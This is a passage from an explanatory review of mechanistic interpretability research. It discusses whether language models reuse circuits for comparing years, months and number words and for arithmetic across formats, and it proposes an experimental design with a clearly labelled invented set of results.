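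Their result doesn't apply when the map is linear, as in the distributed alignment search that Feucht and colleagues and Hindupur and colleagues used. Using a linear map assumes that models store the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for that assumption, reporting that nobody had yet found a non-linearly stored causal variable in a pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly. Whatever map researchers use, they can run the same search on a model with random weights. If it succeeds there too, the result reflects the map more than the trained model.

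Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. For some purposes, it may be enough for an explanation to predict what a model will do or allow people to control it. That standard would be reasonable for someone who wants to correct errors in date comparisons, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether the model has a general "later than" operation, because a lookup table and a comparison could make the same predictions on every prompt tested so far. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests that coarser descriptions could help, since several redundant parts can then count as one, but acknowledges that current measures still don't single out one explanation.

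In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying it. They make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, then compare the internal representations. If a model's representations are no closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model, the two get a high score. Among small networks they built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, the method distinguished those that sorted the list from those that counted duplicates. On the name task, the average score was at least 0.73 within each of the two families tested, GPT-2 and Pythia, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

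The method can also compare two tasks in one model, so researchers could apply it to the year and month tasks. But similar representations don't show that a state from one task would work in the other. Making the variants also requires knowing which parts of the model lie outside the circuit, and this is uncertain if several circuits fit.

Testing several tasks together may reduce the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues found fewer valid explanations when they trained their small networks to compute more logic gates at once, up to four. For the year circuit, a lookup table of two-digit endings and a general comparison both fit the original prompts. Only the general comparison predicts that moving a start year of 03 into a month prompt would make the months from April onwards more likely.

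## Does a shared circuit predict what a model gets right?

If a model uses the same mechanism for digits and number words, it should be more likely to solve a sum written in words when it uses the same parts as it does for digits. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), de Varda, Pandey and colleagues tested this on 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their test covers addition and subtraction, not comparison. It goes further than counting shared parts by using a circuit found in one format to predict which problems a model will solve in another.

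Each model got the same 2,000 problems in four formats: digits ("44 + 22 ="), English words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), Spanish words and Italian words. Each problem had two or three numbers of two or three digits, with plus or minus signs between them. Every prompt began with one solved example in the same format.

### Finding the circuit for digits

The researchers used attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate like those in Li and Subramani's study. They compared each problem with a copy in which every plus is a minus and every minus a plus, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. The model's own answers to the two prompts are ŷ and ŷ′. Its preference for the first answer on a prompt z is

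m(z) = log P(ŷ | z) − log P(ŷ′ | z)

The researchers rescaled this preference so that it is 1 on the original prompt x and 0 on the flipped prompt x′:

M(z) = (m(z) − m(x′)) / (m(x) − m(x′))

Each MLP neuron then gets a score:

attribution = (activity on x − activity on x′) × gradient of M

The researchers took the gradient on the flipped prompt and scored the neurons at the last position, just before the model answers. The numeric circuit is the 1% of neurons with the highest average attribution on problems written in digits.

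Other studies usually score the model by the correct answers, here 66 and 22. But if a model wrongly completes the English version with "fifty-six", scoring it by "sixty-six" would pick out neurons that favour an answer the model didn't give. Using the model's own answers traces what it did, which matters because the models get most problems written in words wrong.

The contrast also limits what the circuit can contain. Both prompts include 44 and 22, so a neuron that only represents one of these numbers is equally active on both and scores zero. The circuit, which includes no attention heads, therefore consists of neurons that respond to the operation or its result.

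### Overlap and loading

To compare formats, the researchers calculated the Jaccard index between the numeric circuit and the top 1% of neurons for each kind of number word. For a single problem, they used loading, which is the sum of the attributions of all neurons in the numeric circuit.

Here is an invented example, with a numeric circuit of only three neurons and the problem "forty-four plus twenty-two equals":

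| Neuron | Activity with "plus" | Activity with "minus" | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| **Loading** | | | | **0.50** |

A loading of 0.50 means that giving these three neurons their "plus" activity should restore about half of the preference for the original answer. If the Spanish version only raised neuron A from 1.0 to 1.5, with the same gradient, its loading would be 0.05, and the model's preference would come almost entirely from other neurons.

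### Formats, models and single problems

The models did well on digits and much worse on words. In the table, the last two columns concern single problems.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numeric circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models | Models where loading significantly predicts success | Median correlation of loading with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
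| Digits | 87.4% | | | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 12 of 13 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 11 of 13 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 9 of 13 | 0.29 |

Two random sets that each contain 1% of the neurons have an expected index of 0.005, so all three overlaps are far above chance. An index of 0.145 means that the English and numeric circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. For the Spanish and Italian circuits, the share is about one in seven.

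The order of the formats is weak evidence by itself, because there are only three formats and the models probably saw more English than Spanish or Italian in training, which could raise both accuracy and overlap. Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, report a related pattern, in which languages with more maths-specific parameters tend to have higher scores. Accuracy could therefore depend on how much of the model is used for maths in a given language, rather than on how much of that is also used for digits.

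The correlations across models are rough estimates because there are only 13 models. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval is about 0.34 to 0.92 for English and −0.11 to 0.81 for Italian. The Italian correlation could therefore be as strong as the English one, or there could be no correlation. Several of the models also belong to the same family, and a larger model might have both higher accuracy and more overlap. The paper reports no correction for size.

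The results for single problems avoid these issues because they compare problems within one model and one format. The correlation of 0.38 is moderate and accounts for about 14% of the variation in success. Problem difficulty might explain some of the correlation, since adding three three-digit numbers is harder than adding two two-digit numbers and might also engage the circuit less. The paper gives no separate results for problems of equal length.

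### Why failure is easier to predict

When a problem has a low loading on the numeric circuit, the model almost always gets it wrong. Accuracy rises with loading, but a high loading doesn't guarantee a right answer. We would expect this if the circuit were necessary but not sufficient for solving problems in words. A model could carry out the addition in the usual way and still fail because it misread one of the number words.

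Some of this asymmetry arises because the models rarely succeed. For the median model, always predicting failure in Italian would be right about 93% of the time. Uncertainty about the outcome also has to grow as accuracy rises from zero towards 50%, where uncertainty is highest.

In a further experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, 80% of the sampled answers in every format were right. Loading on the numeric circuit still correlated with success in the word format, at 0.30 to 0.38. Loading therefore predicts success even when most answers are right, although the paper doesn't report whether failure was still easier to predict than success.

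Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, give more detail on why a model can fail even when its usual circuit is active. They checked whether circuits for several tasks give the same answers as the full model, including the same wrong answers. On the name task in GPT-2 small, four circuits agreed with the model on 97 to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11 to 42% of those it got wrong.

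The researchers then added 63 combinations of a head and a position to the circuit other researchers had found by hand. On new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75% of the model's errors, up from 14%, while its agreement with the model on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

They also traced the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced. In 107 of them, replacing the information about the sentence's object, such as "bone", with information from the word "snack" restored the right name. Much of this effect passed through heads in the original circuit. Parts outside a circuit can therefore cause a mistake by changing the input to parts inside it.

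Zhang and colleagues left out the year task because GPT-2 small's top answer is always right on the original sentence. The year circuit can also cause errors, such as giving a later year for the start of an event. High activity in that circuit would therefore be a poor sign of a correct answer unless we also knew that the sentence required a later number.

### Comparing loading with simpler predictors

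Loading is useful as a predictor only if it adds to what methods that take less compute can predict. On Llama 3.1 8B, de Varda and colleagues compared it with two probes and two measures of the model's confidence. They trained the probes on 2,000 separate problems written in digits to predict from the model's internal state whether it would answer correctly. The strongest confidence measure was answer entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

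| Format | Variation in success attributed to loading | Attributed to answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading predicted success at least as well as both probes in every format, and it still contributed significantly when all five predictors were in the analysis. Because the probes could have picked up how hard a problem was, this is some evidence that loading doesn't just reflect difficulty. Answer entropy is the better predictor in Spanish and Italian and requires only one run of the model, but loading links success to particular neurons.

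The researchers stress that their method needs no correct answers, only a format that the model handles well. The format requirement matters, since the numeric circuit's correlation with success on problems written in words fell to between −0.05 and 0.11 when they found the circuit using only problems that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong. They had only 400 wrong answers, compared with 1,600 right ones, so some of the drop may be noise. A circuit found from 400 right answers would have been a fairer comparison.

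Digits aren't always the best format either. In a test by Naganna and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B solved 21% of multiplication problems written as plain calculations, 48% written as word problems and 73% written as Python code. Code would therefore be the natural starting point for that task.

Any format can serve as the starting point if the model answers enough examples in that format correctly. In the samples where 80% of answers were correct, circuits found on number words had correlations of 0.26 to 0.28 with success on digits and 0.30 to 0.53 with success on words. These results are consistent with a shared mechanism, but the higher correlations for words suggest that the verbal formats also share something that isn't needed for digits.

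### Do the neurons cause the answers?

Attribution patching is an approximation, so de Varda and colleagues also patched the neurons directly in all 13 models. They ran the flipped prompt, set the numeric circuit's neurons to their activity from the original prompt, and measured how much of the preference for the original answer returned.

In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the patch restored more of the preference on problems that the model had answered correctly, and the difference was significant in 32. The link with accuracy was much weaker for random sets of neurons with the same number in each layer. The numeric circuit therefore influences the answers to problems in words, and more so when those answers are right.

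Random neurons are an easy baseline to beat, though. If neurons that help produce confident answers of any kind predicted success equally well, we would learn little about addition from the result.

### Circuit stability

The closest earlier work is by Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*. Sun divided a task into subtasks and measured whether the model relied on the same connections for each. For every subtask s, Sun estimated how much worse the model would do without each connection and ranked the connections by this figure. Stability is then

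stability = average of ρ(s, s′) over pairs of subtasks

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. If there are several ways to divide the task, the lowest average counts. This measure uses the whole ranking, so it doesn't need a cutoff such as the top 1%.

Sun studied addition in Gemma 2 2B, using two numbers of one to eight digits each and treating each of the 64 combinations of lengths as a subtask. Linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced roughly five groups, such as sums of equally long numbers and sums in which the first number is longer. With a threshold of 0.4, all the subtasks fell into one group, so they do have something in common.

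The groups matched some differences in accuracy. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers, for example from 8 + 2 digits to 2 + 8, sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%, although addition doesn't depend on order. The ranking of the model's connections also differed between the two orders. Accuracy fell sharply between some neighbouring combinations in different groups, such as 6 + 6 digits and 6 + 7 digits, and more smoothly within a group. Sun fitted curves to two of the groups with an R² above 0.99, but a curve with three adjustable parameters will fit almost any smooth decline over so few points.

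Sun's second experiment shows that a change of circuit can be a good or a bad sign, depending on the task. In expressions that contain only "not", "true" and "false", parentheses never change the value. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, nevertheless used different circuits with and without them, and its accuracy dropped by 40% when Sun added them. In expressions with "and", adding parentheses can change the value. The circuits differed there too, but accuracy stayed about the same, and Sun considers this difference appropriate. Stability therefore predicts success only once researchers have decided which subtasks should share a circuit.

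De Varda and colleagues faced a similar but easier decision, because "44 + 22" and its verbal versions have the same answer. They also predicted success on individual problems, whereas Sun compared average accuracy across subtasks. Sun acknowledges that the experiments cover few models and tasks, and that a model could carry out the same algorithm with different circuits.

### Shared neurons and shared computations

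Prediction strengthens the case for reuse because it could easily have failed. Parts that every task needs might be no more involved in right answers than in wrong ones. De Varda and colleagues also found their circuit using digits and tested it on words, which comes close to testing the strongest of the five claims about reuse, that the parts do the same work on a new kind of input.

However, they measured which neurons the formats share, not what those neurons compute, as they acknowledge. Those shared neurons might only raise the logit of an answer the model has already computed, like the neurons that Naganna and colleagues moved between formats. A high loading would then still correlate with correct answers.

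They also have no theory of why overlap and success go together, or when the relation should break down. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) gives a partial theory for models that sort inputs into classes. It proves that, in the limit of perfect accuracy on a changed kind of input, a model must keep the same circuit for each class. A model whose circuits change therefore can't be perfect, but the proof doesn't guarantee that a model with unchanged circuits will succeed. This agrees with the finding that failure is easier to predict than success.

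In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) link predictions of a model's behavior to a stated algorithm. In one task, they asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether an item's price lies between two others. The algorithm for this task makes two comparisons, checking that the price is above the lower bound and below the upper one.

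For each new prompt, the researchers ran interchange interventions, copying the state for one step of this algorithm from that prompt into prompts the model had already answered correctly. They counted how often the resulting answer matched the algorithm's prediction. The table shows how well this method and two others separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

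| Method | Original prompts | After a change of currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the internal state | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Probe at the last position | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The probe was best on familiar prompts but did much worse when the researchers changed the currency format, for instance by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Moving the state still predicted well, and across all five tasks it was the best method in 8 of 10 tests with changed prompts. These results link success to the comparison itself more directly than neuron overlap does. But a new currency is a small change, since the model still compares numbers between 0 and 20.

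Huang and colleagues also found states in early layers that strongly affected the answer but did little to predict whether it was right. They suggest that the model computes these states easily whether or not its final answer is right. A state that only carries the start year could likewise affect every answer without predicting whether the model will compare the years correctly.

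## What experiment would test year comparison as a general operation?

A good test must distinguish a shared comparison mechanism from several things that resemble one, such as attention heads that fetch the relevant word in any task. The design proposed below combines existing methods from studies of other questions. The combination, the suggested thresholds and some of the controls are new, and nobody has run the whole experiment.

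### Three explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose a model completes years, number words and months with later members of the sequence. Three hypotheses could explain this:

1. One shared comparison. The model turns "1732", "four" or "March" into a position in an order, and the same parts then favour later positions for every type.
2. Shared reading and answering. The same parts find the starting item and help produce the answer, but each type has its own parts for the comparison.
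3. Separate lookup tables. The model stores acceptable continuations for each starting token, and the circuits for two types have no more in common than those for two unrelated tasks.

Testing on years and prices can't distinguish these hypotheses, because a table with a row for "32" would work for both tasks. It can still help check the method. The year circuit recovers close to 90% of GPT-2 small's performance on prices, so a test that finds nothing shared between the two tasks probably isn't sensitive enough.

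### Choosing the inputs

Each type needs a sentence that calls for a later member and leaves several possible answers. The sentences should otherwise be as similar as possible.

| Type | Prompt | Starting item in the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Years | "The [noun] ran from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 1701 |
| Prices | "Prices at the [noun] ran from $1732 to $17" | $1701 |
| Number words | "Tickets for the [noun] ran from number four to number" | one |
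| Months | "Within 1732, the [noun] ran from March to" | January |
| Weekdays | "Within one week, the [noun] ran from Wednesday to" | Monday |
| Letters | "Shelves at the [noun] ran from letter D to letter" | B |

The starting item and the answer should each be a single token, not counting the century digits. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reports that all seven weekdays are single tokens in GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Number words would stop at "twelve", which also matches the number of months.

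GPT-2 small is the natural model to start with because researchers already know its year circuit. If it can't handle some of the types, the experiment could use GPT-2 XL, which has the same vocabulary.

Letters would be the held-out type. There are 26, they don't wrap around, and they have no obvious connection to digits. They are also a hard case, since the last-digit edits that changed a successor head's output for numbers and months didn't work for letters. Researchers could check in advance that the model gives later letters, because this involves only its output. They would write down their predictions before examining its internal activity on letters.

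### Wrap-around, succession and corrupted prompts

An event that starts in November can end in February, so "February" is a mistake only if the prompt says the event ends in the same year. Researchers can test whether the model uses the phrase "Within 1732" by removing it and checking whether earlier months become more likely. Some people start the week on Sunday, so it is safer to leave Sunday out of the scoring for weekdays. Models can also make errors when counting past the end of a cycle. When Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to count forward by up to one full cycle, it was right 82% of the time for months and 92% for weekdays, and most of its errors came when the answer passed the end of the cycle.

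The model might also name only the next member, which is succession rather than comparison. Neither of the scores from the original year task would reveal this. If a model gives all its probability to April after March, its probability difference and its cutoff sharpness are both 100%. A further score could ignore the neighbouring members:

distant difference = (sum of p(m) for all m ≥ s + 2) − (sum of p(m) for all m ≤ s − 2)

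Here, s is the position of the starting item and m runs over the positions in the sequence. A model that always predicts the next member scores 0. A model that spreads its probability evenly over April to December after March scores 8/9 (89%). Only March to October have distant months on both sides. With Sunday left out, only Wednesday and Thursday have distant weekdays on both sides, so weekdays can provide little more than supporting evidence.

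Each type also needs its own corrupted prompt. For months, replacing "March" with "January" changes only the month's place in the calendar. Replacing it with "01" would also change the kind of token, so patching would find parts that recognise months. For letters, B is a safer choice than A because "from A to Z" is a stock phrase.

Even well-chosen replacements lower the probability difference by different amounts. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over all later members. Replacing March with January lowers the difference from 1 to 0.64, because two of the eleven months that now share the probability are too early. Replacing 1750 with 1701 lowers it to 0, but replacing 1703 with 1701 lowers it only to 0.96. Recovery divides by this drop, so for 1703 a small change in the circuit's score would change recovery a lot. Wu and colleagues suggest that very small denominators may be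 why scores for individual prompts vary so much. Averaging the scores over all starting items before dividing would reduce the problem.

### Confirming the behaviour and finding the circuits

Researchers should set their criteria before looking at any results. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) did this in *Test, then Route*, a study of how models follow rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They analysed a model only if it got at least 85% of the answers right.

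The same threshold could apply to forced-choice accuracy here, which is the share of prompts with a positive probability difference. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses this measure to study how models learn the year task during training. Cutoff sharpness should also be above zero for most starting items, to exclude models that ignore the starting item. The average distant difference should be at least 0.3, to exclude models that mostly name the next member.

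The next step is to find a circuit for each type separately, because a search on mixed prompts can join two unrelated mechanisms into one circuit, as Rai and colleagues showed. Each search should use two methods, because Li and Subramani found an average correlation of only 0.36 between the scores that two methods gave a model's components on the same example.

The experiment could reasonably locate circuits with one attribution method, which estimates each part's importance, and one mask-optimisation method, which learns which parts to switch off. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found that these two families of methods located circuits best in *MIB*, a benchmark with four tasks and five models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, adds that combining methods and filtering out parts with unstable contributions both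 worked well. The experiment should score circuits over a range of sizes, as the competition did.

Researchers should also repeat each circuit search on resampled prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a limited sample. It reports each circuit's error and how much the overlap between circuits found in repeated searches varies.

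For each type, researchers would also find a circuit for copying, with prompts such as "The [noun] began in March and ended in the same month,". Parts found only in the "later than" circuit are candidates for the comparison. Parts in both circuits mostly find the starting item or produce the answer. This division would misclassify any part that helps with both copying and comparing, so it is only a starting point for the later steps.

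### Statistical tests of a circuit

Before comparing two circuits, researchers need to know that each one explains well how the model does its task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposed five statistical tests and applied them to six circuits, including a simplified version of the year circuit.

| Test | What the circuit has to do | Result for the year circuit |
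|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Outscore the full model about as often as the model outscores it | Fails, with a higher score on only 7% of prompts |
| Independence | Leave behind, when removed, a model whose scores are unrelated to the full model's | Fails |
| Minimality | Contain no unnecessary connections | Fails, since about half can go without loss |
| Sufficiency | Match the full model more closely than random circuits do | Passes, even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections |
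| Partial necessity | Do more damage when removed than a random circuit of the same size | Passes |

To pass the equivalence test, the circuit has to outscore the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts, allowing for sampling error. The researchers test independence by measuring how closely the damaged model's scores follow the full model's, then shuffling the scores many times to see how strong a relationship could arise by chance.

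For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues estimate the effect of removing an unnecessary connection by adding a random path to the circuit, removing one of the new connections, and recording how much the score changes. They did this 10,000 times for the year task. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary unless removing it changes the score clearly more than removing these random additions does.

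The tests of sufficiency and partial necessity used 100 random circuits to check whether the real circuit beats at least 90% of all such circuits. To pass at the usual 5% significance level, it must beat at least 96 of the 100.

Equivalence is a harsh test, because a circuit that scores slightly lower than the model on every prompt fails completely. But equivalence and independence are easier to pass with less data, since a circuit passes when the researchers find no significant problem. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these two tests miss a real problem. They also found that replacing the year circuit's activity with activity from the 1701 prompts did more damage than doing the same to the entire model, but this didn't happen when they used zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by.

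In the proposed experiment, each circuit should pass the tests for sufficiency and partial necessity. The minimality test can help trim unnecessary connections, which could distort the overlap between two circuits. To extend the partial necessity test to a second task, researchers would remove the parts found on years, run the model on months, and compare the loss in performance with that from removing each of 100 random sets. *CircuitKIT* scores circuits on six separate properties, because changing the kind of ablation can reverse which of two search methods looks better.

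### Overlap and transfer

Researchers would compare the overlap between each pair of circuits with the random and same-task baselines. High overlap among the candidate comparison parts would suggest that the circuits share a mechanism for comparison. If only the other parts overlap highly, that would suggest the circuits share the steps for reading the input and producing the answer, but not the comparison itself.

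But low overlap wouldn't rule out a shared comparison. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, had five Pythia models copy sequences of tokens and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The 75 circuits they found looked specialised for common or rare tokens, but worked about equally well on both. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequency groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. "March" and "thirty-two" also differ in how common they are, and that alone could make their circuits differ.

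Researchers should run each circuit on the other's task, but a circuit found on years may fail on months only because it lacks the heads that fetch a month. They should therefore also test a hybrid that combines the comparison parts of the year circuit with the reading and answering parts of the month circuit, and a second hybrid that does the reverse. If the comparison is shared, both hybrids should recover nearly as much performance as the native circuits. A third hybrid with random parts in place of the comparison would show how much the reading and answering parts achieve by themselves.

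These tests should keep only the connections that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection from the selected parts could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If these tests kept them all, a hybrid could pass because of connections that aren't in either circuit.

A failure to find a difference is informative only if the test could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this with small models trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. They first confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the model, and their method detected the difference. They also calculated that the smallest accuracy advantage their transfer test would detect 80% of the time was between 1.3 and 2.6 percentage points. The proposed experiment could include copying and comparing, which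 should differ, along with years and prices, which should match.

### Removing the shared comparison

Next, researchers would remove the parts shared by the year and month circuits that may perform the comparison. If both circuits use the same comparison mechanism, the model should stop favouring later years and months. It should still be able to copy, and to name the next month or year in prompts such as "began in March and ended in the following month,".

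If copying fails too, the removed parts probably help with reading the prompt or producing the answer. If comparison and next-member prediction fail but copying still works, the parts may handle order more generally. That would still be reuse, but "later than" would be too narrow a description. An unrelated task, such as choosing between two names, would show whether the damage is broader. Removing random sets with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks would provide a baseline.

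### Moving the starting point

The most informative step is an interchange intervention on the starting item. Researchers would take the part of the model's state that represents "October" in a month prompt and insert it in place of "four" in a number-word prompt. If both types use the same positions, the likely answers should change from "five" to "twelve" to just "eleven" and "twelve". To measure this, researchers can define the cutoff as the position c with the largest rise in probability from one member to the next:

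cutoff = the value of c for which p(c + 1) − p(c) is largest

The cutoff should move from 4 to 10. If the model simply copied the moved item, the largest rise would be from 9 to 10, and the cutoff would be 9.

The timing of the intervention matters. Thavarasa and Sukumar separated the result of a comparison from the answer by swapping the answer words in some of their rules, so that "greater than 5" being true did not always make the answer "dog". In Gemma-3-4B, moving the state at the end of the prompt transferred the truth value up to layer 22 and the answer word from layer 23. But they found a similar stage when the rule was about whether a letter was a vowel. A truth value that works for both years and months would therefore show only that the model stores the results of many tests in the same way. To test for a shared comparison, researchers have to move the starting item before the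 model compares it with anything.

Even then, the cutoff might move because the model represents "tenth" in the same way for months and number words, while using a separate comparison for each. The number-word comparison could then process the moved state correctly. To rule this out, researchers would repeat the intervention after disabling the parts of the model found to compare months. The cutoff should stop following the moved item if the comparison is shared, but should still follow it if number words have their own.

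A learned direction may fit only the examples used to find it. Thavarasa and Sukumar trained one that switched the answer between "dog" and "cat" every time on new prompts, but it switched "fox" and "owl" in at most 1.3% of cases. Researchers should therefore learn the direction for position on some types and test it on others. Feucht and colleagues did something similar for addition, learning directions from plain sums and using them to change answers about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", for instance, changing the internal sum from 7 to 6 should produce June instead of July. The method worked on all three types, but they had to make the signal ten times stronger than usual, so the later layers may rely on more than these directions.

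As a further control, researchers should test an intervention of the same size in a random direction, which should have little effect. They should also discard cases where the intervention breaks the model's answer, for example those where less than 30% of the probability remains on number words.

### Predicting the results for letters

Before examining letters, researchers would write down which parts should matter and how much. They might predict that a letter circuit using the comparison parts from years will recover nearly as much of the model's performance as the native letter circuit. They might also predict that removing the shared comparison parts will reduce the model's choice between later and earlier letters to near chance, and that in at least half of cases, moving the position will move the cutoff with it. They would need to search for the parts that read and produce letters,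 but would reuse the comparison parts from years.

The three hypotheses make different predictions at most steps:

| Step | One shared comparison | Shared reading and answering | Separate lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Favours later members | Favours later members | Favours later members |
| Overlap | Usually high among comparison parts | High only among reading and answering parts | No higher than for unrelated tasks |
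| Transfer of comparison parts | Works in both directions | Fails | Fails |
| Removing shared comparison parts | Comparison fails and copying survives | Little effect | Little effect |
| Moving the starting item | Cutoff follows, unless the other type's comparison parts are disabled | Cutoff may follow, even with those parts disabled | Cutoff doesn't follow |
| Letters | Comparison parts carry over | Only reading and answering parts carry over | Nothing specific carries over |

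### Which results would refute the claim?

The claim that comparison is a general operation would be wrong if the model handled letters well but the comparison parts from the other types had no effect on how it handled them. It would also be wrong if the hybrids failed in both directions in a test sensitive enough to detect sharing between years and prices. If the cutoff still followed the moved item after researchers disabled the supposedly shared parts, that would be strong evidence against the claim, unless backup parts had taken over. Researchers could check for backups by also disabling the number-word comparison parts.

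Wrong answers alone wouldn't refute the claim, because a model could make a shared comparison and then fail to convert the result into a letter. Llama 3.1 sometimes fails in a similar way on questions about months, calculating the right sum and then giving the wrong month. When Feucht and colleagues moved the internal state from such questions into plain sums, they found the correct sum in 63% of cases.

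### An invented set of results

Suppose researchers ran the experiment and got the following results. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Distant difference | Years 0.71, number words 0.52, months 0.58, weekdays 0.05, letters 0.49 |
| Overlap of comparison parts, years and months | 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random sets and 0.55 for reworded year prompts |
| Recovery on months | 81% with comparison parts from years, 85% with the native circuit, 20% with random parts |
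| Recovery on years | 84% with comparison parts from months, 88% with the native circuit, 17% with random parts |
| Accuracy without the shared comparison parts | Later months fall from 94% to 56%, copying from 99% to 96%, next month from 91% to 85% |
| Cutoff follows a month moved into number words | 68% of cases, or 9% with the month comparison parts disabled |
| Recovery on letters | 24% with comparison parts from years, 83% with the native circuit, 21% with random parts |
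| Cutoff follows a month moved into letters | 6% of cases |

Weekdays are excluded at the first step because the model almost always names the next day. The overlap between years and months is well above chance but below the figure for reworded year prompts, so it doesn't settle whether year comparison is a general operation.

The transfer results are clearer. If resampling the prompts typically changes recovery by 6 percentage points, the hybrids do as well as the native circuits in both directions. Removing the shared parts affects comparison a lot and copying only a little, so these parts do more than read or write months. The moved cutoff also depends on the month comparison parts, which is evidence against a separate comparison mechanism for number words.

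The results for letters then contradict the prediction. The model favours later letters, but the comparison parts from years help little more than random parts, and a moved month doesn't shift the cutoff. We would conclude that this model uses a shared comparison for years, number words and months but handles letters differently, so it doesn't have a general "later than" operation.

The researchers might then claim more narrowly that the shared comparison covers anything with a familiar number, such as March, which is month 3. They would need to test this claim on a new held-out type, such as the words "first" to "twelfth", because they would have formed it after seeing the results.
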